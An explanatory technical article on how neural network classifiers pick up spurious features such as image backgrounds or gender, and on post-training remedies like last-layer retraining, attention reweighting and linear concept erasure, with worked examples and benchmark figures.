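# Removing biased or spurious features from neural network representations after training

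## What is a spurious feature, and why does a network learn it?

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples, and it can pick up any feature of them that helps to predict the label. Some of these features are ones its designers intended it to use, such as the shape of a bird. Others, called spurious features, predict the label only because of how the data happened to come together, such as the scenery behind the bird, the hospital that took an X-ray, or the gender of the person a biography describes. A network that relies on spurious features can score well on held-out data from the same source and fail on data from elsewhere. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing how they train networks, and to repair trained networks by removing the unwanted feature from the internal representation or disconnecting it from the decision.

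Most classifiers have two parts. All layers but the last turn an input into the *representation*, a vector h of often one or two thousand numbers. The last layer, the *head*, usually computes a linear score w·h + b for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A *core feature* has a relation to the label that should hold wherever people use the model. A *spurious feature*, or biased feature, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably once the model is in use. It becomes a *shortcut* when the network uses it to make decisions.

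### Waterbirds and its relatives

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with altered scenery. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind stand in front of the matching background, which gives these counts:

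| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Each cell of the table is a *group* of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but misclassify every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which rule a network has learned. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

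*Ordinary training*, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over all n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ). The loss ℓ grows as the prediction for input xᵢ gets further from its label yᵢ. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, this way until it fitted every training image. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group.

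Worst-group accuracy varies widely with the training settings. With a heavy penalty on large weights, the same team got 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group. Later papers that also started from a pretrained ResNet-50 report very different worst-group accuracies for ordinary training. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 73.8%, while *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) reports 11.8%. Because baselines differ this much, it helps to check them before comparing methods across papers.

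Another image task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The network predicts whether a person's hair is blond or dark, and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 94.8% accuracy overall but 41.1% on the worst group.

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person holds, with gender as the spurious feature. Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his" narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifiers identified their occupation correctly. The remaining gap still correlated with the share of women in each occupation, though the correlations fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

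Waterbirds is artificial, but networks also learn spurious features from real data, such as chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on images from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images carried a pneumonia label, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images pooled from the two and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. It reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of the pooled score must have come from telling the hospitals apart, since ranking the images by hospital alone already gives an AUC of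 0.861.

The team then varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common in the samples from both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the direction of the change is clear.

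Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It was in this network that they saw the metal tokens, which technicians place in the corner of the image, stand out. Later papers often cite the study for a network that read these tokens. But most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would probably have changed little.

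### Why minimising the average loss picks up the shortcut

A small example with two features shows the mechanism. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature c, also +1 or −1, agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, and the spurious feature s agrees in 95%. Given the label, the two features err independently. By Bayes' rule, each feature then contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right:

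log [P(y = +1 | c, s) / P(y = −1 | c, s)] = c · log(0.90/0.10) + s · log(0.95/0.05) = 2.20 c + 2.94 s

Training a linear head on a fixed representation is logistic regression, which arrives at these weights with enough data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves more generally that a feature that agrees with the label with probability p gets the weight log(p/(1−p)), divided by the feature's magnitude.

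When c and s disagree, the sum takes the sign of s, so the prediction follows the shortcut. This is the right decision on the training distribution. The features disagree in 14% of examples. Only the core feature is wrong in 9.5% of all examples, and only the shortcut is wrong in 4.5%, so following the shortcut is correct in about 68% of disagreements. Overall, the classifier is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a classifier that uses the core feature alone.

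If the classifier is used on data where s agrees with the label only half the time, its accuracy drops to 50%, while the core-only classifier still scores 90%. If the correlation reverses, so that s agrees in 5% of cases, accuracy drops to 5%. This is a normal result of training, which optimizes average performance on the training distribution, where the shortcut helps. Whenever the core feature is imperfect, making the classifier robust therefore lowers its accuracy on data like the training data, by five percentage points in this example. To outweigh the shortcut, the core feature would have to agree with the label more than 95% of the time, and with several shortcuts it would have to outweigh their sum.

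### Why the reliance persists when the core feature is perfect

The example does not explain why networks use the background in Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines the label. The best possible predictor for the training distribution therefore ignores the background. Ordinary training could find that predictor but does not, and two explanations for this have some support.

One reason a network learns spurious features is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if a single threshold separates the classes, and k − 1 pieces if the classes alternate along the feature in k slabs.

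They then built datasets in which a simple and a complex feature both predict the label. In one, each image stacks a handwritten digit (0 or 1) on top of a small photograph (a car or a truck), and both halves always match the label. Four image architectures reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photographs in the test images did not change their accuracy, but randomising the digits reduced it to chance. One of the four architectures reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

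The bias toward simple features persisted even when it reduced accuracy. On synthetic data with one linear feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many seven-slab features that each predicted it 100% of the time, fully connected networks reached about 95% test accuracy. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the linear feature was randomised.

These datasets are constructed. Extending the results to real shortcuts requires assuming that spurious features tend to be the simple ones, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is a hypothesis. More recent work finds that the effect occurs only under certain conditions.

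- Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A complex feature takes more bits to describe, and it repays them only when there are enough examples whose labels it predicts better. More data can therefore move a network off a trivial shortcut, and in other regimes it can move the network onto complex cues that are themselves unreliable.
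- *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the classical optimiser, with Muon, which learns features more evenly. With a faint spurious pixel in digit images, the simplicity bias of gradient descent helped, because the digit was the dominant feature. With a bright pixel it hurt.
- *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a case closer to practice: in texture tasks, networks can learn from a few low-frequency features although the many high-frequency ones predict better.

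Simplicity cannot fully explain why models learn shortcuts, because they still do so when the core feature is equally simple. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on inputs with 300 coordinates. One coordinate, the core feature, was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of examples and was 10 times larger. The remaining 298 were noise. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples, with a loss near 10⁻⁹, but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

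Their explanation depends on the *margin* of an example, y(w·x), which measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the *maximum-margin solution*, which is the shortest weight vector w that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin through the core coordinate alone requires a weight of 1, while reaching it through the shortcut requires only 0.1 because the shortcut is ten times larger.

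The shortcut predicts the wrong label for the exceptions, but the model can memorise them through the noise coordinates. In high dimensions, this adds little to the length of the weight vector, because the right noise weights raise the margins of the memorised examples in proportion to the dimension d and disturb the other examples only in proportion to √d. A vector that combines the shortcut with memorisation can therefore be shorter than one that relies on the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if three conditions hold: the exceptions are fewer than a tenth of the data, d is large compared with their number, and B is large enough. Such a model does no better than chance on new exceptions.

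The result fails without conditions of this kind. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a case with one clean core coordinate, one two-valued shortcut and no noise. The data then consist of four distinct points, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut entirely. The paper traces reliance on the shortcut in richer data to two causes.

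The first is geometric. In image data, the weight norm that a model needs to separate the classes by the core feature grows with the number of examples. Separating only the few exceptions to the shortcut therefore takes a much smaller norm than separating everything, so the smallest-norm solution uses the shortcut for the majority. For a shortcut of size 1, the weight on the shortcut is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the norm needed for the exceptions divided by the norm needed for all the data. As exceptions become rare, r goes to zero and this weight approaches 1.

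The other cause is that training stops before gradient descent can undo its early reliance on the shortcut. At the first step, all examples have about the same loss, so the weight on a shortcut that agrees with the label with probability p moves in proportion to (2p − 1)B, or 0.9B at the 95% correlation in Waterbirds. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative share, but only like 1/log t after t steps, which is too slow to matter in practice. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by copying majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks relied more on the shortcut even though copying examples doesn't change the geometry of the data.

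The simplicity and margin accounts are in tension. Shah and colleagues argue that the trained network has a smaller margin than it could have had by using both features, while Puli and colleagues argue that the drive towards a large margin causes the reliance on the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues' theorem concerns linear models, which cannot use slab features, so both accounts can be correct for their own cases. It is unsettled which one describes a large pretrained network. This matters for repair after training, because a new head cannot use a core feature that the earlier layers never computed.

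### Present, used, and stable

Three questions about a feature have different answers and require different evidence: whether it is present in the representation, whether the head uses it, and whether its relation to the label will change in deployment. Much confusion in the literature comes from treating them as the same question.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network's representation can contain the information needed to identify a bird even when the background outweighs it in the final score. Their ordinarily trained Waterbirds network had 73.8% worst-group accuracy, but reached 93.7% when they replaced the background of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the same grey images. Even a network trained without exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background went from 38.4% to 94%.

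All of these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the bird features may have come partly from pretraining. The team repeated the test without pretraining, on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier fitted to the frozen representation to test what can be read from it. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the probe recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit matched every time, the networks scored 0% on the worst group, but the probe still recovered the core feature if the lower half of the image showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much less well if the lower half showed a car or truck.

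A network's outputs not reacting to a feature is thus weak evidence that the feature is absent. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the car-and-truck task using a different method. It treats the top-ranked components of the trained networks as their most important features, and finds that the networks do respond to the photographs.

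A spurious feature can also stay in the representation without affecting the decision. If h = (c, s) and the head has weights (1, 0), a probe can read s perfectly, but no prediction depends on it. Lu and Ji found something close to this on Waterbirds. A linear probe predicting the background within each bird class was 85.0% accurate after ordinary training, and 84.6% accurate on average across seven methods meant to reduce reliance on the background. Yet one of those methods, which retrains only the head, raised worst-group accuracy from 11.8% to 81.3%. A probe therefore measures whether a feature is present. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the feature, in the input or the representation, and checking whether the prediction changes.

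Training data alone cannot establish whether a feature's relation to the label will hold in deployment. In the two-feature example, nothing in the figures 90% and 95% marks one feature as core. If the names "bird" and "background" were swapped, the data would stay the same, but the right feature to rely on would change. Alavi shows formally that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this the "no fair lunch" problem and conclude that every method for mitigating bias makes causal assumptions, whether or not its users state them. They also prove that if deployment data follow the training distribution, a method cannot remove information that ordinary training would have used without reducing performance, as with the five points lost in the example.

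Even a stable feature may not be useful. Zech and colleagues describe X-rays of collapsed lungs that already show the chest tube used to treat the condition. A network that detects the tube might do well at every hospital but still be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no tube yet.

Knowledge of which features are spurious has to come from outside the pairs of inputs and labels. It can come from group labels or from data divided into *environments*, which are subsets collected under different conditions, such as at different hospitals. It can also come from edits that change the suspected feature but not the label, such as swapping an image's background, or from an expert's judgement that a feature should not affect the decision.

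### Two families of remedy

*Representation rectification*, or post-hoc correction, modifies a network that has already been trained. It changes either the representation, for example by deleting a direction from h, or how later layers use it, for example by fitting a new head. It assumes that the representation already contains the core feature and that the spurious feature only outweighs it.

*Invariant training* acts earlier, changing the objective or the data so that the network relies only on features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, groups or edits. The best-known examples are group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that work equally well in every environment. Invariant training does not need the core feature to have survived ordinary training, but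 it requires retraining the network.

Few papers use these two names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe a field split into communities that seldom cite one another and that write about shortcut learning, simplicity bias, distributional robustness, invariant risk minimisation or the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by picking up unrelated signals. Fairness researchers write about fair representations, and Lu and Ji use the term "association unlearning". The families overlap in practice. For their own comparison, Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO, which is normally used to train a network from the start, to networks that were already trained and biased.

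## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

If a trained network already represents the core feature but gives it too little weight, retraining the last layer should fix the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues based Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) on this idea, and it has become a common baseline for correcting networks after training. How well DFR works depends on what the earlier layers have computed and whether a linear last layer can separate the core feature from the shortcut.

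### Deep Feature Reweighting

DFR starts with a network trained in the usual way and a second, much smaller set of examples whose groups are known, usually the validation set. It has four steps.

1. Freeze the network, discard its head, and compute the representation h of every example in the second set. Rescale each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance.
2. Keep all examples of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
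3. Fit a new head to these m examples by logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, this means minimising (1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights of the ten heads.

The two-feature example from the previous section shows why balancing the groups works. In a balanced set, the shortcut agrees with the label half the time, so its weight falls from 2.94 to log(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the core feature keeps its weight of 2.20. The representation does not change, so the shortcut can still be read from it.

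The penalty matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 images, while the representation has 2,048 coordinates, so an unpenalised head can fit the images using irrelevant coordinates. Dropping the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%. The penalty strength λ is the only setting to tune.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature because they are common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy,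 in per cent.

| | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

DFR comes within three points of group DRO in every comparison, although it needs group labels only for the validation set, while group DRO needs them for every training example. Some loss in average accuracy is to be expected, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut helps.

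The new head's accuracy also depends on which examples it is trained on. When the team drew the balanced set from the training data instead, worst-group accuracy reached only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network has already fitted those examples, so their representations differ from those of new examples in the same group. To check this explanation, the team withheld the minority groups while training the network, then used them to fit the head. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments.

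That check is also the best evidence for the paper's surprising claim that ordinary training already learns the core feature. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, once the minority groups were removed from the training data, the spurious feature alone predicted every label. Networks trained on this data had worst-group accuracies of 31.9% and 8.4%. Retraining the last layer raised these to 89.9% and 66.5%, which would be impossible if the representations contained no information about birds or toxicity.

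*Complexity Matters* (2024) proposes that retraining the last layer reduces the network's reliance on a subnetwork that computes the spurious feature. The improvement from retraining was largest early in training.

### What pretraining contributes

The image networks in these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, and the text networks were versions of BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the image networks from random weights instead, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%, but on CelebA it still raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. Waterbirds has far fewer training images than CelebA, too few to learn good bird features from scratch. The claim about ordinary training therefore holds on CelebA without pretraining, but on Waterbirds it depends largely on features learned from ImageNet.

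*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) examined this dependence across six datasets, adding satellite images and chest X-rays to the original four. They used DFR to measure each representation by fitting the best head they could on it, then compared the worst-group accuracies.

Before DFR, ordinary training reached 68.8% on Waterbirds and group DRO reached 90.6%. After DFR, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. With DFR applied to both, no group-robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any dataset. DFR also didn't improve the best group DRO models, except on the satellite images, where the validation and test images were more recent than the training images. Although group DRO trains the whole network, most of its benefit on these benchmarks seems to come from the last layer.

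The choice of network and pretraining made a much larger difference. The team trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays. Except on the X-rays, a model's worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with its average accuracy beforehand. ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA when pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection. On the X-rays, DFR often failed to improve the original model at all, apparently because its last layer already weighted the features well.

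The networks learned very little of this from the benchmark's own training set in the case of Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new head, compared with 92.9% after training on it. For one large ConvNeXt, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. ImageNet-22k includes many of the same bird species as classes, and Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning. On the other datasets, training on the target data helped every model.

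Their results also show that choosing a network by its worst-group accuracy before the repair can discard the one that would be best afterward. On CelebA, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) account for this by saving several versions of a network during training, fitting a balanced head to each, and choosing the version with the highest worst-group accuracy after the repair.

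### Doing without group labels

Correcting bias by retraining only the head predates DFR. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021), Du, Mukherjee and colleagues wanted classifiers that do not discriminate by gender or race, but doubted that anyone could remove all information about these attributes from a representation. Their method, RNF, freezes everything except the head and pairs examples that have the same label but different values of the sensitive attribute. It then trains the head on the midpoint of each pair's representations, (h₁ + h₂)/2, with the average of the original network's two predictions as the target.

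Suppose one coordinate of h is +1 for men and −1 for women. At the midpoint it is 0, so the head cannot learn to associate it with the label. But a coordinate that is always 0 also produces no gradient, so a linear head's weight on it would stay at its initial value. RNF's second loss term addresses this by moving the input from the midpoint towards one member of the pair and penalising any change in the prediction.

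RNF can use guesses from a second network, whose bias is deliberately amplified, instead of attribute labels. Du and colleagues train that network with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. The gradient is p^q times the cross-entropy gradient, so examples the network already predicts well count for more. Among people with the favourable label, the method assigns those with confident predictions to the privileged group and the rest to the unprivileged group. It does the reverse for people with the unfavourable label.

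One test used a medical-expenditure dataset with race as the attribute and measured fairness as the sum of the group differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, where 0 is parity. The sum was −0.210 after ordinary training and −0.099 after RNF with guessed attributes, while accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.9%. Assigning the attribute at random still gave −0.163, because some random pairs differ in race. About two fifths of the improvement therefore required no information about race. Using true attribute labels instead of guessed ones improved the fairness results by a further 10% on average across datasets.

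*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead uses the network's mistakes to find the shortcut. The reasoning is that if a network assigns the same class to a waterbird and a landbird, the two images probably share a feature that the network wrongly uses as evidence for that class. The method uses held-out examples with class labels and has two stages.

The method first learns a K-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of a matrix A. Projecting the representation h onto this subspace gives P h, with P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. The method chooses A so that the old head, given only P h, still reproduces the network's original prediction, right or wrong. A second term keeps P h close to h. The method then refits the head by minimising λ · L(h)/L(P h), where L is the average loss against the true labels. This ratio is small when the head does well on the full representations and badly on the projections.

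This procedure doesn't guarantee that the shared feature is spurious. Two similar-looking birds of different classes would also produce a shared prediction, and the subspace could then include part of the core feature. Still, the experimental results are encouraging. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent when no method had group labels, even for choosing settings. In these experiments, DFR balanced classes instead of groups. CheXpert is a chest X-ray dataset with race and gender as spurious features.

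| | Ordinary training | DFR, class labels only | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 72.2 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | 22.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| MultiNLI | 67.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| CivilComments | 58.5 | 76.6 | 79.9 |

The Waterbirds row is weak evidence of how well these methods work without group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the Waterbirds validation set is already fairly balanced across groups, so a head fitted to it avoids most of the spurious correlation whatever the method. CelebA's validation set has the same imbalance as its training set, and ShortcutProbe scores 11 points higher there than class-balanced DFR. That is still about five points below the 88.3% that DFR reached with group labels in the original paper, from a similar starting point.

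Zheng and colleagues also replaced the learned subspace with a random one on CheXpert. The random subspace still worked better than no penalty, so part of the benefit does not come from finding the shortcut. When they built the probe set from Waterbirds training images, the method barely improved on ordinary training, because the network classified nearly all of those images correctly, so there were few mistakes to learn from. ShortcutProbe therefore needs data that the network was not trained on and that contain exceptions to the shortcut, instead of group labels.

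### Where a new head falls short

Retraining the last layer can leave much of a network's bias in place. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset with the original textures removed. This raised the figure to 34.0%, about a fifth of the way to the 81.4% reached by a network trained on the stylised images from the start. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

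Some of the missing information may exist earlier in the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They fit the classifier to a selection of features from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining more than the last layer, however, can lower accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block of layers on the small balanced set, accuracy on the worst CelebA group fell from 88.3% to 83.0%, and it fell to 77.8% when they retrained everything from scratch.

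In other cases the core feature reaches the last layer but is mixed with the spurious one. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied this on Waterbirds with a frozen, ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. A head trained on the biased training set had 60.2% worst-group accuracy. Keeping only the 100 coordinates that responded most to the bird rather than the background raised this to 67.7%. The team then used group labels to learn a linear transformation that split the representation into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. A head on the bird part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after compression to 20 dimensions.

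So the two features shared many coordinates, but a linear map could largely separate them. Claims about "entangled" features should be judged with this in mind, because a linear head can also combine coordinates. A coordinate that responds to both bird and background is a problem only if no weighted combination cancels the background and keeps the bird, or if there are too few examples to find one.

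Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of the mixing to a specific operation. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a grid of positions, each with a vector Aₚ of d numbers describing that part of the image. Most such networks then apply *global average pooling*, which averages these vectors over all N positions to give h = (1/N) Σₚ Aₚ. Since the head is linear, its score is

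w·h = (1/N) Σₚ w·Aₚ

The same weights w therefore apply to every position, so the head cannot skip the positions where the lake is. To keep the lake from affecting the output, these weights must give roughly zero for every kind of lake patch and still tell birds apart.

Chew and Wang measured this mixing with stacked images like those described earlier, with a digit as the spurious half and a photograph from one of ten classes as the core half. They swapped each half for one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The core half's share of the total change is the *core effect percentage*. It was around 50% for whole channels (one coordinate of Aₚ across all positions), but often close to 0% or 100% for single positions within a channel. The network had represented the two features at different positions, and pooling merged them.

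Their method, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted one and trains the weighting together with the head on a small balanced set. In its simplest form, a learned query vector q scores each position, and the scores become weights that sum to one:

aₚ = exp(q·Aₚ/√d) / Σᵣ exp(q·Aᵣ/√d),  h = Σₚ aₚ Aₚ

A position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, whatever it contains. The weights depend on the image, so the bird can be anywhere in it. The full version uses several queries, adjusts them to the image in a first attention layer, and lets different groups of channels attend to different positions.

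On the stacked images, the core effect percentage of the final prediction was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after DAR. A network trained on data where the digit had no relation to the label scored 95.6%. These images suit the method well because the two features never overlap.

DAR beat DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points across six image benchmarks, using networks trained from random weights and 1,000 balanced images to correct them. On Waterbirds, DAR improved accuracy only from 73.3% to 74.6%, while group DRO reached 76.7%. These figures are averages over the minority groups, which are usually higher than worst-group accuracy. For example, ordinary training reaches 90.8% on CelebA by this measure.

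Chew and Wang's ablations, most of them on a task with four kinds of animal and misleading backgrounds, test several explanations for the gain.

- **More trainable parameters.** Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head involves substantially more parameters than DAR, but it improved only modestly on DFR and stayed behind DAR.
- **The design of the attention module.** Accuracy fell when they used a single query, a single attention layer or a single group of channels, and also when they gave the module information about where each position lies in the image.
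- **Separation in space.** On coloured digits, where the colour is spurious and covers exactly the same pixels as the shape, DAR did about as well as DFR. Attention over positions has nothing to select when both features occupy the same place.

They also trained the underlying network with spectral decoupling, a loss meant to keep a dominant feature from suppressing the learning of others. Both DFR and DAR then did better, and DAR kept its lead. Izmailov and colleagues had found that group DRO hardly improved the representation, but they left open whether another objective could improve it for a given network, and named the research behind spectral decoupling as one candidate. This ablation suggests that spectral decoupling can help, at least on one benchmark, and that improving the features and improving the last layer are complementary.

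## How can an attribute be projected out of a frozen representation?

Retraining the head leaves the spurious feature in the representation, where any head later fitted to biased data can use it again. *Concept erasure* keeps the network frozen but changes its representation h by passing it through a function r. This function is chosen to change h as little as possible while preventing a predictor from recovering an attribute z, such as the background or a person's gender, from r(h). Fitting r requires representations with attribute labels, but most methods don't use the class labels.

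The methods below are linear, meaning that r multiplies h by a matrix P and adds a constant. They protect against linear predictors, such as the usual head, but a nonlinear probe can often still recover the attribute.

A representation of two numbers, h = (c, b), is enough to compare ways of projecting out an attribute. Here c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and b is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The aim is to erase b and keep c. The two features agree in 90% of images. Each feature averages zero because its two values are equally common, so the covariance of c and b is the average of their product, 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8.

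### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeats two steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the current representation. For an attribute with two values, this gives one weight vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every representation, replacing h with h − w(w·h)/(w·w). The result lies in the *null space* of w, the set of vectors that w scores as zero, so this classifier no longer works.

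One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier can usually find the attribute along another direction. INLP therefore continues, removing one dimension each round, until no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than guessing its most common value.

In the example, b is itself a coordinate, so the least-squares classifier has w = (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves (c, 0). But c still predicts b correctly 90% of the time, so the next classifier has w = (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), so INLP has erased both the background and the bird. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that enough rounds can shrink larger representations to zero too.

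Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. They took the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words, judged by their position along the line from "she" to "he". A linear classifier initially separated the two sets perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Linear accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, but only to 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions such as "woman" minus "man".

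INLP, using 300 classifiers, also narrowed the gender gap in predicting occupations from BERT representations of the Bias in Bios biographies. The difference in how often men's and women's occupations were correctly identified, measured as a root mean square across occupations, fell from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### One direction can be enough

INLP removes the direction that best predicts the attribute, which is generally not the direction whose removal does most to prevent prediction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for the latter by treating erasure as a game. One player chooses a projection P that removes k dimensions, and the other chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor for what remains:

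min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ·P hₙ)

For squared loss and a single numerical attribute, the game has an exact solution. The best P removes the direction whose entries are each coordinate's covariance with the attribute. In the example, b has covariance 0.8 with c and 1 with itself, so this direction is (0.8, 1), whereas INLP started with (0, 1).

An orthogonal projection that removes the direction (0.8, 1) turns h into (c − 0.8b) times the fixed vector (0.61, −0.49). The covariance of c − 0.8b with b is 0.8 − 0.8 · 1 = 0, so one round of projection is enough, and it leaves one dimension.

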